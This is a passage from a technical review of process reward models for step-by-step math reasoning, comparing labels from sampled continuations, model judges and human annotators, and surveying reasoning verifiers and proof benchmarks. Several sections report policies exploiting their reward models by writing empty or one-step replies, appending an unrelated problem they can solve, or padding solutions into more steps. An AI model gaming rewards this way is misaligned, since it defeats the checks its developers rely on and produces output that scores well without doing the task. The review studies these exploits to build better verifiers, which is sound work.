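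A small Qwen model trained on 50,000 steps labelled this way had an average F1 of 35.5 on *ProcessBench*, compared with 26.6 for the same model trained on Math-Shepherd's labels. The two datasets contain different solutions from different policies, so the threshold may not explain the whole gain. The lenient rule could be the best fixed threshold, and a relative threshold could still be better.

### Hard labels or soft ones?

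Soft labels keep more information than hard labels, but they did not produce better PRMs. Wang, Li and colleagues found no substantial difference between the two, and neither did Zhang and colleagues on their 3 million examples. When Zhang and colleagues removed half of their data as unreliable, hard labels were clearly better in both of their tests.

Zhang and colleagues argue that a step is either correct or not, so a soft label of 3/8 on a valid step teaches the PRM to score sound reasoning too low. A soft label based on eight continuations is also imprecise, with a standard error of up to 0.18. The difference between hard and soft labels may have appeared only after filtering because the filter checks where the first error is. If the check succeeds, the hard labels are right, but a valid step on a hard problem still has its soft label of 3/8. The loss function may also matter, since their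 earlier trials used squared error for soft labels and cross-entropy for hard ones.

### Keeping only the labels that a judge confirms

For that filter, Zhang and colleagues had a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model judge every step, and kept a solution only if the judge's labels and the continuation-based labels placed the first error at the same step. This kept about 40% of 860,000 solutions. A PRM trained on them located errors much better than one trained on all the Monte Carlo labels, and about as well as one trained on the judge's labels for the full set. In Best-of-8, the three PRMs hardly differed.

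Labels can still be wrong when the continuations and the judge agree. Suppose the continuations accept the incorrect step 3 with probability 0.83, and the judge independently accepts it with probability 0.3. Both accept it 25% of the time and both reject it 12% of the time, so about two thirds of the labels that survive the filter for this step are wrong. Most would be right only if the judge accepted the step less than 17% of the time. For errors that completers usually repair, the filter mostly reduces the number of bad examples, and the remaining labels are trustworthy only if the judge is very accurate.

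### SCAN

SCAN cleans the labels without a stronger model. Ding and colleagues keep only problems that the completer solves fairly often, which removes many of the false negatives. They label every step correct in solutions with right answers, and sample continuations only for solutions with wrong answers.

They then soften the labels just before the first step from which every continuation fails, because the real error often comes slightly earlier. Let *c* be the share of successful continuations after a step and *s* the share of successes from the question alone. For up to two steps before the apparent error,

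label = min(*c*/*s*, 1)

Steps before the window get the label 1. In the shirt example, suppose two of eight continuations succeed after step 3, one of eight after step 4 and none after step 5. Ordinary hard labeling would mark steps 3 and 4 as correct and place the error at step 5. With *s* = 0.70, SCAN lowers the labels for steps 3 and 4 to 0.36 and 0.18. Step 2 is before the window, so it keeps its label of 1.

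The cleaning cut the share of noisy labels on *ProcessBench* from 56.2% to 19.1% for the Llama completer, but only from 51.8% to 29.4% for the Qwen completer. This difference makes sense if most of the remaining noisy Qwen labels come from errors that Qwen repaired on problems it solves easily, because SCAN keeps those problems.

The rise in F1 from 19.9 to 59.1 that Ding and colleagues highlight compares the trained PRM with the untrained model acting as a judge. A fairer comparison combines each set of labels with a filter based on QwQ-32B, a larger reasoning model. With 100,000 examples each, F1 was 52.5 without SCAN's cleaning and 60.8 with it. The PRM that reached 59.1 still had trouble with hard problems, accepting 90.7% of correct grade-school solutions but only 47.8% of correct OlympiadBench solutions.

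### Discarding continuations that correct the step

Xie and colleagues address self-correction by having a model judge check every continuation that reaches the right answer. If a later step explicitly corrects the step being labelled, the continuation counts as a failure for that step. In the shirt example, a continuation that reaches $50 after writing "but 20% off $48 is only $38.40" would no longer count in favour of step 3.

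With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model as both completer and judge, label accuracy rose from 61.0% to 68.2% and F1 from 0.521 to 0.685. The correction can only change labels from "right" to "wrong", so if F1 measures the detection of wrong steps, these figures imply that the correction fixed about 13% of all step labels and introduced errors in about 6%. With a 14-billion-parameter judge, accuracy reached 71.0%, which left 29% of labels incorrect.

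A PRM trained on the corrected labels had an average F1 of 44.3 on *ProcessBench*, compared with 30.4 for one trained on the original labels. In one solution, the policy treated 481 as prime, although 481 = 13 × 37. The PRM trained on the original labels scored that step 88.9 out of 100, and the one trained on the corrected labels scored it 42.6.

The judge checks for explicit corrections, so a continuation that returns to 0.8*p* = 40 without saying so could still count as a success. Continuations that reach the right answer by luck, or because the error doesn't affect it, also still count as successes, because they don't correct the step.

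To deal with the remaining noise, especially valid steps labelled as wrong, Xie and colleagues retrain the PRM in several rounds. Whenever its score differs from a label by more than a set amount, the score replaces the label. F1 rose to 57.4, and the score for the step about 481 fell to 35.8. The procedure relies on strong disagreements usually being caused by bad labels. If the PRM is biased, for example by a tendency to overrate familiar but false rules, it could replace a correct label with an inflated score. The rise in F1 suggests that the procedure helped more often than it hurt.

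### Treating a label as a count

Two successes in eight and four in sixteen give the same soft label, but the second is better evidence. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* trains a PRM on the counts themselves. For each step, the PRM outputs a success probability *μ* and a concentration *κ*, which together define a Beta distribution, a curve showing how plausible each possible success rate is. Training rewards the PRM for giving a high probability to the observed number of successes. The uncertainty of a score is

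standard deviation = √(*μ*(1 − *μ*)/(*κ* + 1))

A score of 0.8 has a standard deviation of 0.20 if *κ* is 3, and 0.05 if *κ* is 63. To choose among solutions, the researchers average the step scores and subtract a penalty for steps with high uncertainty.

They tested the method on problems with images, using labels from 16 continuations per step. In Best-of-16, it beat an ordinary PRM by 1.29 to 3.37 points, depending on the underlying model. A search that stopped sampling once the leading solution was reliably ahead used up to 33.57% fewer tokens than sampling all 16 and was slightly more accurate. But F1 for detecting wrong steps barely changed, moving by −0.57 to +1.16 points.

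This is expected because the method models sampling noise. It can learn that two successes in eight are weak evidence about the success rate, but it cannot learn that the successes came from repairing a mistake. If a strong completer recovers from an error in step 3 nine times out of ten, a PRM trained this way should give that step a score near 0.9, with high confidence.

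## What do labels from people and from language models teach instead?

People and language models label a step by reading it, so they don't mark a wrong step as correct just because a solver could later recover from it. But they can miss errors, and every labelling scheme has to decide how to treat steps that are true but useless.

### How people labelled PRM800K

Lightman and colleagues showed labellers solutions to competition problems, all written by a policy based on GPT-4. The labellers marked each step positive, neutral or negative. They knew the correct final answer but did not see a reference solution. To qualify, they had to agree with the researchers' labels at least 75% of the time on 30 test questions.

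The paper's appendix defines a neutral step as one that is correct, reasonable in context and easy to verify. A positive step also moves towards the solution, and all other steps are negative. The main text is looser and allows a neutral label for a step that is "subtly misleading".

The written instructions settle most of the cases that matter for overrating:

| Kind of step | Label |
|---|---|
| Restates an earlier step or the problem | Neutral |
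| Offers encouragement, such as "Good job!" | Neutral |
| Tries a sensible idea that turns out not to work | Positive |
| Goes in circles or keeps repeating a pattern | Negative |
| Is correct but needs pencil and paper to check | Negative |

These labels only roughly track validity and progress. A step gets a positive label if it is a sensible idea, even if it lowers the chance of success, and a negative label if it skips too much work, even if the inference is valid. Penalising skipped work could also contribute to length bias, because it favours steps that spell out their reasoning.

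In the first phase of the project, which produced about 5% of the labels, labellers rated several candidate steps at each point. The solution then continued from a positive step, or from a neutral one if no candidate was positive. Many solutions got stuck in long runs of neutral steps that sounded reasonable but made very slow progress. Later, when a PRM rated steps instead of labellers, policies similarly learned to plan without solving the problem.

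### Neutral steps counted as right

Lightman and colleagues trained their PRM to predict separate probabilities that a step is positive, neutral or negative. They counted neutral as positive only when they computed scores. Suppose the PRM gives step 1 of the shirt example a 28% chance of being positive, 70% neutral and 2% negative. The step then scores 0.98, but it would score 0.28 if neutral counted as negative.

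Whether neutral steps counted as positive or negative hardly affected Best-of-N accuracy. With the product of step scores, accuracy was 78.2% when neutral counted as positive and 77.4% when it counted as negative, a difference of four problems out of 500. With the minimum step score, the figures were 77.6% and 77.8%, respectively. Developers could therefore remove most of the credit for idle steps with almost no effect on selection accuracy. The choice may matter more in reinforcement learning, where idle steps have done the most damage, but Lightman and colleagues did not train a policy on either score.

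A PRM with only two outputs has to score neutral steps as either right or wrong. Gadetsky and colleagues label each training solution with the position of its first error, so every earlier step counts as right, including the neutral ones.

A PRM800K solution to a problem about the greatest common factor of 20! and 200,000 shows what this can teach. The policy restates the goal, suggests factoring both numbers into primes, and then writes 200,000 as 2⁵ × 10⁴, which is 320,000. The labeller marked the first two steps neutral and the third negative. If neutral counts as right, the only right steps in this solution are a restatement and a plan, while the step that attempts some mathematics is wrong.

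A PRM trained on many such solutions could learn that restating and planning are the safest steps for a policy. That would explain why the PRM that Cheng and colleagues trained on PRM800K scored vague "thinking" steps so highly. The instructions classify repetition as negative, so this PRM probably fails to penalise it because the training data lacked examples, as Cheng and colleagues suggest.

### Stopping at the first error

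In the second phase, labellers read complete solutions and stopped at the first negative step. In the shirt example, they would have stopped at step 3 and left the empty double-check in step 4 unlabelled.

Leaving the steps after the first error unlabelled probably affects how a PRM learns to score checks. A check gets a label only if every step before it is acceptable, so even a useless check will usually reach a true conclusion. The checks that fail to catch an error come after it, where nobody labels them. Checking phrases in the training data therefore appear mostly in sound solutions, and the PRM gets little training to score them low. No experiment has isolated this effect, but researchers could test it by labelling the steps after the first error and training a second PRM with those labels included.

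The rule also handles omissions awkwardly. In an example from the instructions, the policy solves *x*² + *x* = 0 by considering the case where *x* is not 0, finds *x* = −1 and gives that as the answer. Labellers may mark the step about the non-zero case positive or neutral, since it contains nothing false. They mark the final answer negative because the policy never returned to *x* = 0.

### Choosing solutions that fool the PRM

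In the second phase of labelling, Lightman and colleagues mostly chose "convincing" wrong solutions, which reached a wrong answer but scored highly with their current PRM. The PRM must have overrated at least one step in each. The researchers retrained the PRM on the new labels and repeated the process, for ten rounds in total.

The researchers could not afford to test this strategy with human labellers, so they simulated it by having their largest PRM label data for smaller ones. Labelling convincing solutions was about 2.6 times as efficient as labelling random ones. Retraining the model that chose the solutions did not help in the simulation, and they could not work out why it was unstable.

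The strategy targets fluent errors well, but it cannot correct high scores for steps that make no progress if their neutral labels count as right. It also largely misses solutions that reach the right answer through unsound reasoning, because it selects only solutions with wrong answers.

Some convincing errors survived all ten rounds. In one problem, Alice and Bob each have a bag with one ball of each of five colours. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, Bob then moves a random ball back, and the problem asks for the probability that the two bags end up with the same contents. The policy counted five favourable outcomes out of 30, one for each colour, and the final PRM accepted that count. There are actually ten, because Bob can return either of two balls of the matching colour, so the answer is 1/3 rather than 1/6.

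The researchers also noticed that their largest PRM leaned slightly towards positive labels, so when they used it to label data for the smaller models, they treated a step as wrong if the PRM gave it more than a 20% chance of being negative.

### Three sources of labels compared

Zhang and colleagues trained the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on labels from continuations, a model judge and people. The table shows how well each PRM did on the OlympiadBench part of *ProcessBench*, then its average F1 over all four parts and its average accuracy in Best-of-8.

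| Labels | Training examples | Errors located (%) | Correct solutions accepted (%) | Average F1 | Best-of-8 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuations (Math-Shepherd's data) | 440,000 | 7.4 | 93.8 | 28.9 | 64.3 |
| Continuations (Zhang and colleagues' data) | 860,000 | 12.7 | 41.3 | 40.1 | 65.9 |
| Model judge | 860,000 | 24.7 | 97.1 | 46.5 | 65.3 |
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 35.7 | 87.3 | 56.5 | 64.9 |

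The second and third rows give the cleanest comparison because the judge's labels and the labels from continuations cover the same solutions. The PRM trained on the judge's labels accepted nearly every correct solution but missed three quarters of the errors. The PRM trained on labels from continuations missed most errors and also rejected more than half of the correct solutions.

Labels from continuations worked better on grade-school problems, where continuations rarely fail after a valid step. The PRM trained on them located 62.3% of errors and accepted 91.2% of correct solutions, compared with 44.0% and 99.0% for the PRM trained on the judge's labels. PRMs trained on continuation labels also don't always err in both directions. The one trained on Math-Shepherd's data was more lenient on OlympiadBench than most of the others, though its training solutions came from different policies.

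Human labels gave the best average F1 from the smallest set, but they covered different solutions, so the selection of convincing errors may explain part of the result. If the 2.6-fold gain in efficiency applied here, 264,000 examples would be equivalent to about 690,000 random ones, which is still fewer than the judge labelled. However, that gain was measured on Best-of-N, and selection may help more with locating errors.

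Zhang and colleagues conclude that human labels generalise better to hard problems, since PRM800K contains only problems from MATH. F1 may exaggerate this advantage because it rewards a balance between locating errors and accepting correct solutions. The PRM trained on human labels located more of the errors than the one trained on the judge's labels (by 11.0 points on OlympiadBench and 7.5 on Omni-MATH), but it accepted fewer of the correct solutions (by 9.8 and 9.1 points). A stricter cut-off for the PRM trained on the judge's labels might have produced some of the same change. The advantage is clearer on MATH, where the PRM trained on human labels located 14.5 points more of the errors and accepted only 4.7 points fewer of the correct solutions.

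### Where a judge's leniency comes from

The judge was Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a general language model from 2024. Zhang and colleagues told it to check whether each paragraph of a solution was logically and mathematically valid, and to stop at the first error. The prompt had no category for idle steps, so a true restatement counted as right, just as it did when developers merged the human labels into two classes.

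Zhang and colleagues also tested this judge directly. On OlympiadBench it located 38.7% of errors and accepted 92.6% of correct solutions, so it was lenient, but less so than the PRM trained on its labels. The same was true on the other three parts of *ProcessBench*. Some of the leniency must therefore arise in training, probably because the smaller PRM cannot recognise every error that the judge caught and accepts the rest by default.

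Leniency varies by judge. GPT-4o located 45.8% of the OlympiadBench errors but accepted only 58.4% of the correct solutions, so its labels would probably have taught a PRM to reject sound steps as well. In tests by Murugaboopathy and colleagues, GPT-5-mini accepted fewer PRM800K steps than people did. Developers could measure a judge's leniency on human-marked solutions before using its labels.

Developers can also ask a judge to identify idle steps. *VersaPRM* (2025) trains a PRM on synthetic reasoning data from many subjects and uses label definitions close to those for PRM800K. Its "OK" class covers correct steps that add little, such as restatements and encouragement.

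It is less clear that judges can apply such a class reliably. *PRO-Step* (2026) describes a PRM for systems that search documents before they answer a question. The language model QwQ-32B labelled its training data, and the researchers compared a sample of the labels with those of a stronger model. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

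Agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.82 for steps that gave an answer and 0.52 for search steps. It was only 0.12 for reasoning steps, where the judge had to decide whether the text added "new useful information". The researchers attributed the low agreement to the subjectivity of that question.

The two models could agree on most steps and still have a low kappa. If both called 90% of steps useful, they would agree 82% of the time by chance, and a kappa of 0.12 would correspond to 84% agreement. They would still mostly disagree about which steps were idle, and those are the labels a developer would need. The kappa estimate may also be imprecise, because reasoning steps made up only 10% of the sample.

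### Do people favour fluent or confident steps?

Song and colleagues assume this preference in their causal diagram but do not measure it. They cite Zhang and colleagues in support, but that study compares sources of labels and does not test how annotators respond to style. Math-Shepherd's labels came from continuations, and those for Qwen's PRM came from continuations and a model judge, so human preferences did not shape the labels of either PRM that Song and colleagues examined.

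Their derivation also assumes a very strong bias. Let *X* be a step, and let *Z* be 1 if it contains the stylistic feature and 0 if not. The label that a PRM learns to expect is

expected label = Σ (expected label for *X* if *Z* = *z*) × P(*Z* = *z* given *X*), summed over both values of *z*

If steps with the feature were nearly always labelled right and steps without it nearly always labelled wrong, this would reduce to the probability that *X* contains the feature, and the PRM would detect only style. Qwen's PRM locates 68.0% of the errors on the MATH part of *ProcessBench* and accepts 90.4% of the correct solutions, so any bias in its labels must be much weaker than in this extreme case.

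*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) hypothesizes that people are more likely to accept a statement as true if it sounds assertive, and that complex language makes a writer seem more knowledgeable. Research on speech has found that a speaker's style affects how much listeners trust what they hear. But the paper is about ratings of whole responses, whereas PRM800K's labellers checked mathematics one step at a time.

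Those labellers also knew the correct answer, and about 87% of the solutions in the second phase did not reach it, so they usually knew there was a mistake to find. This should have made them harder to fool with confident wording. If they still missed a fluent error, they would probably have put the negative label on a later step, since they knew the answer was wrong. The PRM would then learn to treat the fluent error as correct and a step that merely followed from it as wrong.

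The claim that annotators reward fluency or confidence when labelling steps is still an assumption. The closest evidence is that Tan and colleagues' human graders gave slightly higher marks to answers containing a verification phrase, but those answers may have been better in other ways. A simple test would be to write a set of wrong steps in two versions, one confident and one hesitant, and have different labellers judge each version.

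### Same solutions, different labels, different exploits

Gadetsky and colleagues show that labels can affect which worthless text a policy learns to write. They trained two PRMs from the same 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, one on PRM800K solutions with their human labels and the other on the same solutions without labels.

The unsupervised PRM gets its training signal from the probabilities that this language model gives to "+" and "−" after each step. For each possible position *j* of the first error,

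score(*j*) = log(probability that step *j* is wrong) + Σ log(probability that each earlier step is right)

Suppose the language model gives the five steps of the shirt solution these probabilities of being right: 0.95, 0.90, 0.40, 0.80 and 0.50. Placing the error at step 3 gives 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.60 ≈ 0.51 before taking the logarithm, while declaring the whole solution right gives 0.14. The researchers score about 13 solutions together so that the earlier ones act as examples for the later ones. They then train the PRM by reinforcement learning to propose error positions with high joint scores.

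Joint scoring has its own weakness, because the language model also gave high scores to batches where every solution was labeled as error-free, or every one as failing at the first step. The researchers added a penalty that applies when such labels make up more than about three quarters of a batch.

The two PRMs performed almost equally in Best-of-8, with average accuracies of 60.1% for the unsupervised PRM and 60.0% for the one trained on human labels, but they gave very different results when used as rewards. Training against the human-labelled PRM made all three Qwen policies collapse into empty or very short replies, in fewer than 50 iterations for the 7-billion-parameter mathematics model. With the unsupervised PRM, both mathematics models finished training without collapsing, and the smaller one averaged about 4 points higher than it did when trained on final answers alone.

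The third policy, a general 7-billion-parameter model, exploited both PRMs. It began to write blank lines after about 30 iterations against the human-labelled PRM, and learned to write one sensible step and stop after about 100 iterations against the unsupervised one. When asked for the values of *n* that satisfy |2*n* − 7| = 3, it wrote only that either 2*n* − 7 = 3 or 2*n* − 7 = −3. The PRM scored this 0.99, which is reasonable for a valid and useful step but far too high for an incomplete answer.

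These two PRMs differ in their labels and in their training method. To separate the effects of these differences, Gadetsky and colleagues trained a third PRM by ordinary supervised learning on labels from the unsupervised PRM. The general policy still exploited this third PRM, but by putting a complete solution into one long step.

| Labels | Training method | What the general policy learned to write |
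|---|---|---|
| People | Supervised | Almost nothing |
| None | Reinforcement learning | One good opening step |
| The unsupervised PRM's verdicts | Supervised | A whole solution as one step |

Changing only the labels removed the empty replies, so the researchers conclude that the kind of exploit depends mainly on the labels. The experiment supports this for empty replies, though they tried the third PRM on only one policy. Writing the solution as one long step is a much milder failure, and the example they print reaches the right answer and checks it properly. The reward was roughly the lowest step score, so in a one-step solution only one score has to be high.

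More accurate labels do not explain the difference, because on its own training solutions the unsupervised PRM found the human-marked error in only 33% of the flawed solutions and accepted only 65% of the correct ones. Human labels are not the only source of the problem, because the policy that Tiwari and colleagues trained against Qwen's PRM also ended up writing a single empty sentence.

One possible explanation is that the two PRMs give different default scores to replies with almost no content. The human-labelled PRM gave near-empty replies about 0.65, not far below the 73.1% of PRM800K steps that are labelled correct. A PRM trained on harsher labels would have a lower default, so a near-empty reply would score lower than a sound opening step. Comparing each PRM's score for blank text with the share of correct steps in its training labels would test this without training another policy.

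## Do verifiers that reason before scoring overrate the same steps?

Verifiers that write out their reasoning catch many wrong steps that other PRMs accept. But they still miss gaps in arguments, and policies have learned to exploit these verifiers.

A generative PRM writes an analysis of a step before giving its verdict, while most PRMs turn the text directly into a number. Writing the analysis lets the PRM recompute the step. For step 3 of the shirt example, it could take 20% off $48 and get $38.40 instead of $40. The verdict then depends on comparing those two numbers, so it matters less that the false rule looks familiar.

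*Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Cong and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a similar error. One solution gave 1 as the value of 0 raised to a huge power, citing the rule that any positive integer to the power 0 is 1. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model with no PRM training rejected the step, writing that the rule was right but that 0 was the base here.

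However, a PRM that writes out its reasoning may still not check the step. For example, it could write "a 20% rise reverses a 20% discount, so this is correct", which only repeats the mistake.

### ThinkPRM

Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reward Models That Think*, trained a generative PRM called ThinkPRM on 1,000 written checks of solutions from PRM800K. A 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, QwQ-32B-Preview, wrote the checks, and the researchers kept those that were reasonably short, followed the required format and agreed with the human label on every step. These covered about 8,000 step labels, roughly 1% of the dataset.

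ThinkPRM beat number-only PRMs trained on all of PRM800K by up to 8 F1 points on *ProcessBench*. It also beat them at choosing among solutions in subjects that neither kind had trained on, by 8 points in physics and 4.5 in programming. But it still accepted about half of the wrong steps on *PRMBench*.

Without this training, the same reasoning models were unreliable judges. Changing a few words of the instructions could change F1 by 3 to 4 points. Many outputs contained no usable verdict because the model got stuck in loops, ran out of space or re-solved the problem instead of checking the solution. Some of ThinkPRM's advantage over these judges therefore comes from giving a usable verdict more often.

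Solving the problem again is a poor substitute for checking the steps, even when the judge solves it correctly. A judge that gets $50 can reject an answer of $48, but its own answer doesn't show that step 3 introduced the error. The judge would also accept a circular solution that reaches $50.

Khalifa and colleagues report two weaknesses that training did not remove. The score is the probability of a word such as "correct", which tends to be close to 0 or 1, so it is a poor measure of how doubtful a step is. Also, once the PRM labels one step wrong, it is more likely to label later steps wrong. *ProcessBench* would not reveal the second weakness, because it tests only the position of the first error.

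### Does the writing itself help?

Fan and colleagues tested this by prompting the same Qwen model with and without a written analysis. Its F1 on *ProcessBench* was 63.8 with the analysis and 47.5 without it. Training then raised F1 by 13.9 points with the analysis and by 0.7 points without it.

Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025), in *ScalePRM*, found a small difference in the other direction. They had a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model check each solution 16 times, took a majority vote on every step, and trained two 14-billion-parameter PRMs on the results. The PRM that gave only verdicts reached an F1 of 67.5, while the one that also wrote explanations reached 65.7. The two findings are compatible because the verdict-only PRM learned from labels that a larger model produced by reasoning in writing. A PRM can apparently gain some of the benefit of written checks through its labels.

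The verdict-only PRM's F1 was 63.9 with a single check per solution, and voting raised it. Voting removes occasional mistakes but makes common ones more consistent. If a judge misses an error 30% of the time and its checks are independent, a majority of 16 checks will accept the faulty step only 3% of the time. If it misses the error 70% of the time, the majority will accept the step 93% of the time.

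Rahman and colleagues also showed the judge the right answer, which gave an F1 of 66.4. They argue that knowing the answer leads the judge to accept flawed steps in solutions that reach it. That may happen, but their results don't establish it. If each of these labels came from a single check, the score should be compared with 63.9, which would mean that knowing the answer helped.

### An unrelated problem earns full marks

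A 7-billion-parameter Qwen policy averaged 47.4% over six benchmarks when trained with rewards from the PRM that wrote explanations, compared with 44.1% with the verdict-only PRM and 43.9% with a reward based on final answers. On each of the two AIME contests, it solved one more problem out of 30 than the policy trained on final-answer rewards.

These results required strict rules about solution format. Without those rules, the reward from both PRMs reached its maximum within 50 to 100 training steps while accuracy fell almost to zero. The policy had learned to attempt the assigned problem and then append an unrelated one that it could solve.

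One problem asked how many minutes a walk takes, including a coffee stop. The correct answer is 204. The policy answered 2.5, its estimate of the walking speed, then switched to an unrelated exercise, multiplying a small matrix by −½. The PRM gave it full marks. The policy that Tan and colleagues trained against a model judge also switched to an unrelated exercise, so this weakness has appeared in two different generative verifiers.

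Rahman and colleagues stopped the exploit by allowing only one answer and no text after it. This protects the reward but doesn't make the PRM better at detecting that a solution has gone off topic.

Another version of the reward gave credit for the share of steps that the PRM accepted:

reward = 0.4 × (accepted steps / all steps) + 0.6 × final verdict

The policy learned to split its work into more steps. At training step 80, it took 19 steps to find the number bases in which 17 divides 97. At step 270, it took 39, beginning with a remark that it needed to understand the problem and its notation. The longer solution also wrongly listed 14 among the divisors greater than 16 before discarding it. One rejected step lowers the reward by 0.021 in a 19-step solution but by only 0.010 in a 39-step one, so padding reduces the penalty for each mistake.

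Most of the added steps were true, and the PRM correctly marked them valid, but the reward formula then rewarded padding. But length also seems to have affected the PRM's scoring. In another run, Rahman and colleagues found that it performed poorly on very long solutions and marked few of the steps wrong.

### Learning to check steps from outcomes alone

Fan and colleagues trained step checkers without step labels. In their method, TIPS, a model reads a solution, writes out its reasoning, labels each step and predicts whether the whole solution is right. The reward is 1 if that prediction is correct and 0 otherwise. For the shirt solution, a model that recomputes the discount is more likely to predict that $48 is wrong, so training reinforces the recomputing.

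A 4-billion-parameter Qwen reasoning model's F1 rose from 60.3 to 85.2 after training on 3,200 solutions. The table compares the model with other verifiers on *ProcessBench*. The ScalePRM figures come from Rahman and colleagues, and the rest come from Fan and colleagues.

| Verifier | Grade-school problems | Omni-MATH | Average of four sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| ThinkPRM, 14B | 65.3 | 52.9 | 59.1 |
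| ScalePRM, 14B, verdicts only | 72.0 | 65.7 | 67.5 |
| GenPRM, 32B | 83.1 | 72.8 | 77.6 |
| Qwen's PRM, 72B, number only | 87.3 | 71.1 | 78.3 |
| Claude 4.7 Opus as judge | 85.3 | 73.4 | 79.3 |
| GPT-5.4-Instruct as judge | 89.8 | 69.1 | 79.4 |
| TIPS, 4B | 89.5 | 80.0 | 85.2 |
| o1-mini as judge | 93.2 | 82.4 | 87.9 |

Some of the 25-point gain may come from better use of existing ability. Before training, the model scored only 52.1 on grade-school problems but 70.1 on the harder MATH problems, so difficult mathematics can't have been its main obstacle. Training also hardly improved its choice among eight solutions, raising average accuracy from 72.8% to 73.3%.

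Fan and colleagues explain why rewarding outcomes can teach step checking with a lower bound on the information that the written thoughts contain about which steps are right:

information about the steps ≥ *A* − *B* − *C*

*A* is the uncertainty about the outcome before the model writes anything. *B* is the binary entropy of the model's error rate, which measures the uncertainty its errors leave. *C* is the uncertainty about the outcome that would remain if the validity of every step were known. If *A* is 1 bit, *C* is 0.2 bits and the model is wrong 10% of the time (so *B* is 0.47 bits), the thoughts must contain at least 0.33 bits of information about the steps.

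The bound does not guarantee that the step labels are right, and it weakens when *C* is large, which may happen when unsound steps lead to right answers. A model that rejects the circular step in the solution that reaches $50 may also reject the whole solution and lose the reward, so TIPS could teach a model to overlook such steps. TIPS scores 80.0 on Omni-MATH, which would be hard to reach if it missed all of them, but Fan and colleagues don't report these cases separately.

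Some models do learn a shortcut. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct quickly got better at predicting outcomes, but its F1 for locating errors peaked early and then fell. A version of the same model that had learned reasoning from DeepSeek-R1 improved at both. Gains were also smaller for software agents that use tools, with the share of first errors located rising from 43.7% to 49.1%. An agent may fail because it leaves out an action, and no single step shows that omission.

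### Strong models on hard proofs

*ProcessBench* now overstates what verifiers can do. For *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) had experts mark 1,860 steps in solutions that GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote for recent Olympiad problems. Qwen's 72-billion-parameter PRM scored 78.3 at locating the first error on *ProcessBench* but 37.3 on these solutions, where GPT-5 scored 69.7. GPT-5 scored 85.8 at judging individual steps in them. The weakest verifiers accepted nearly every step.

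The benchmark counts an unjustified claim as wrong, and a fairly strong open model from ByteDance often failed to catch such claims. In one solution, Gemini made a general claim but proved it for only one input. The ByteDance model accepted the step without mentioning the gap.

Raising the reasoning effort of gpt-oss-120B from low to high increased its step F1 from 61.5 to 74.6. For the smaller gpt-oss-20B, a majority vote among up to 16 quick checks was hardly better than a single check, which suggests that quick checks tend to miss the same errors.

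Newer models still miss many errors in advanced mathematics. In *AdvancedMathBench*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) collected 888 model-written proofs at undergraduate and doctoral level, and experts judged each one. The table's last column counts a rejection only if the model's explanation also matched the experts' analysis closely enough.

| Model | Valid proofs accepted (%) | Invalid proofs rejected (%) | Rejected with a sound explanation (%) |
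|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, highest effort | 78.9 | 73.3 | 55.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1 | 70.6 | 55.8 |
| GLM-5.2 | 82.5 | 66.9 | 51.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.0 | 49.0 | 39.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4 | 37.9 | 35.0 |

The researchers favoured plausible proofs that another model judged inconsistently across repeated attempts, so ordinary proofs should be easier to judge. But small PRMs are not the only lenient verifiers. Claude Opus 4.8 accepted 62% of the invalid proofs. GPT-5.5 accepted far fewer, but it also rejected more than a fifth of the valid ones, usually for conventional omissions or harmless choices of notation.

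The errors that GPT-5.5 missed were mostly faulty reasoning (66%), which includes unjustified leaps, circular arguments and false claims. Another 22% were structural, such as incomplete arguments. Only 1% were unsupported premises or misapplied theorems, but errors of that kind made up 10–13% of the failures when GPT-5.5 and a smaller model wrote proofs. GPT-5.5 therefore probably catches misapplied theorems fairly well, although the two sets of proofs differ. The much smaller PRM that Juneja and colleagues trained often missed them.

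Kong and colleagues also trained their own verifier on expert annotations and accepted a proof only if it passed eight separate checks. On 94 held-out proofs, the verifier rejected 85.0% of the invalid ones, up from 77.0% with one check, and reached an F1 of 82.1, compared with 70.6 for GPT-5.5. The other 15% of invalid proofs passed all eight checks. Almost none would have passed if each check had independently had a 23% chance of missing an error, so some errors were consistently hard for this verifier to detect.

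Checking a verifier's explanations can help it accept valid proofs and reject invalid ones. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) uses a second check to reduce the number of faults a verifier invents, which makes it less likely to mark down valid proofs. Kong and colleagues rewarded their verifier for sound explanations as well as correct verdicts, and the share of invalid proofs it rejected rose from 67.3% to 72.1%.

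Other recent results vary with the task. Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, planted errors in solutions to six Olympiad problems and compared models' marks out of 7 with those of experts. They measured agreement using a version of kappa that penalises large disagreements more. Two experts reached 0.76, while every model scored below 0.70 with a reference solution and a marking scheme, and none exceeded 0.53 without them. In one set-up, Gemini 3 Pro gave 1.35 marks too many on average and Kimi K2.5 gave 2.24 too many, but DeepSeek-V4-Flash was slightly too strict.

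Results from theoretical computer science look better. The verifier in *TCS-BENCH* (2026) matched expert judgments over 90% of the time. *TCSAlgBench* (2026) accepts a proof if it passes at least two of three GPT-5.5 checks, and all ten accepted proofs that an author reviewed were correct. This is encouraging, but finding ten correct proofs out of ten would not be very surprising even if a fifth of all accepted proofs were wrong.

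A verifier's performance depends on its prompts and subject knowledge as well as its size. Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, found that small open models were at most about 10% less accurate than leading ones but up to 25% less consistent, and that better prompts brought a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model level with Gemini 3.1 Pro. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) describes flawed proofs that present false facts in a rigorous form. It attributes its checker's failures to unfamiliarity with the subject's conventions rather than weak logic.

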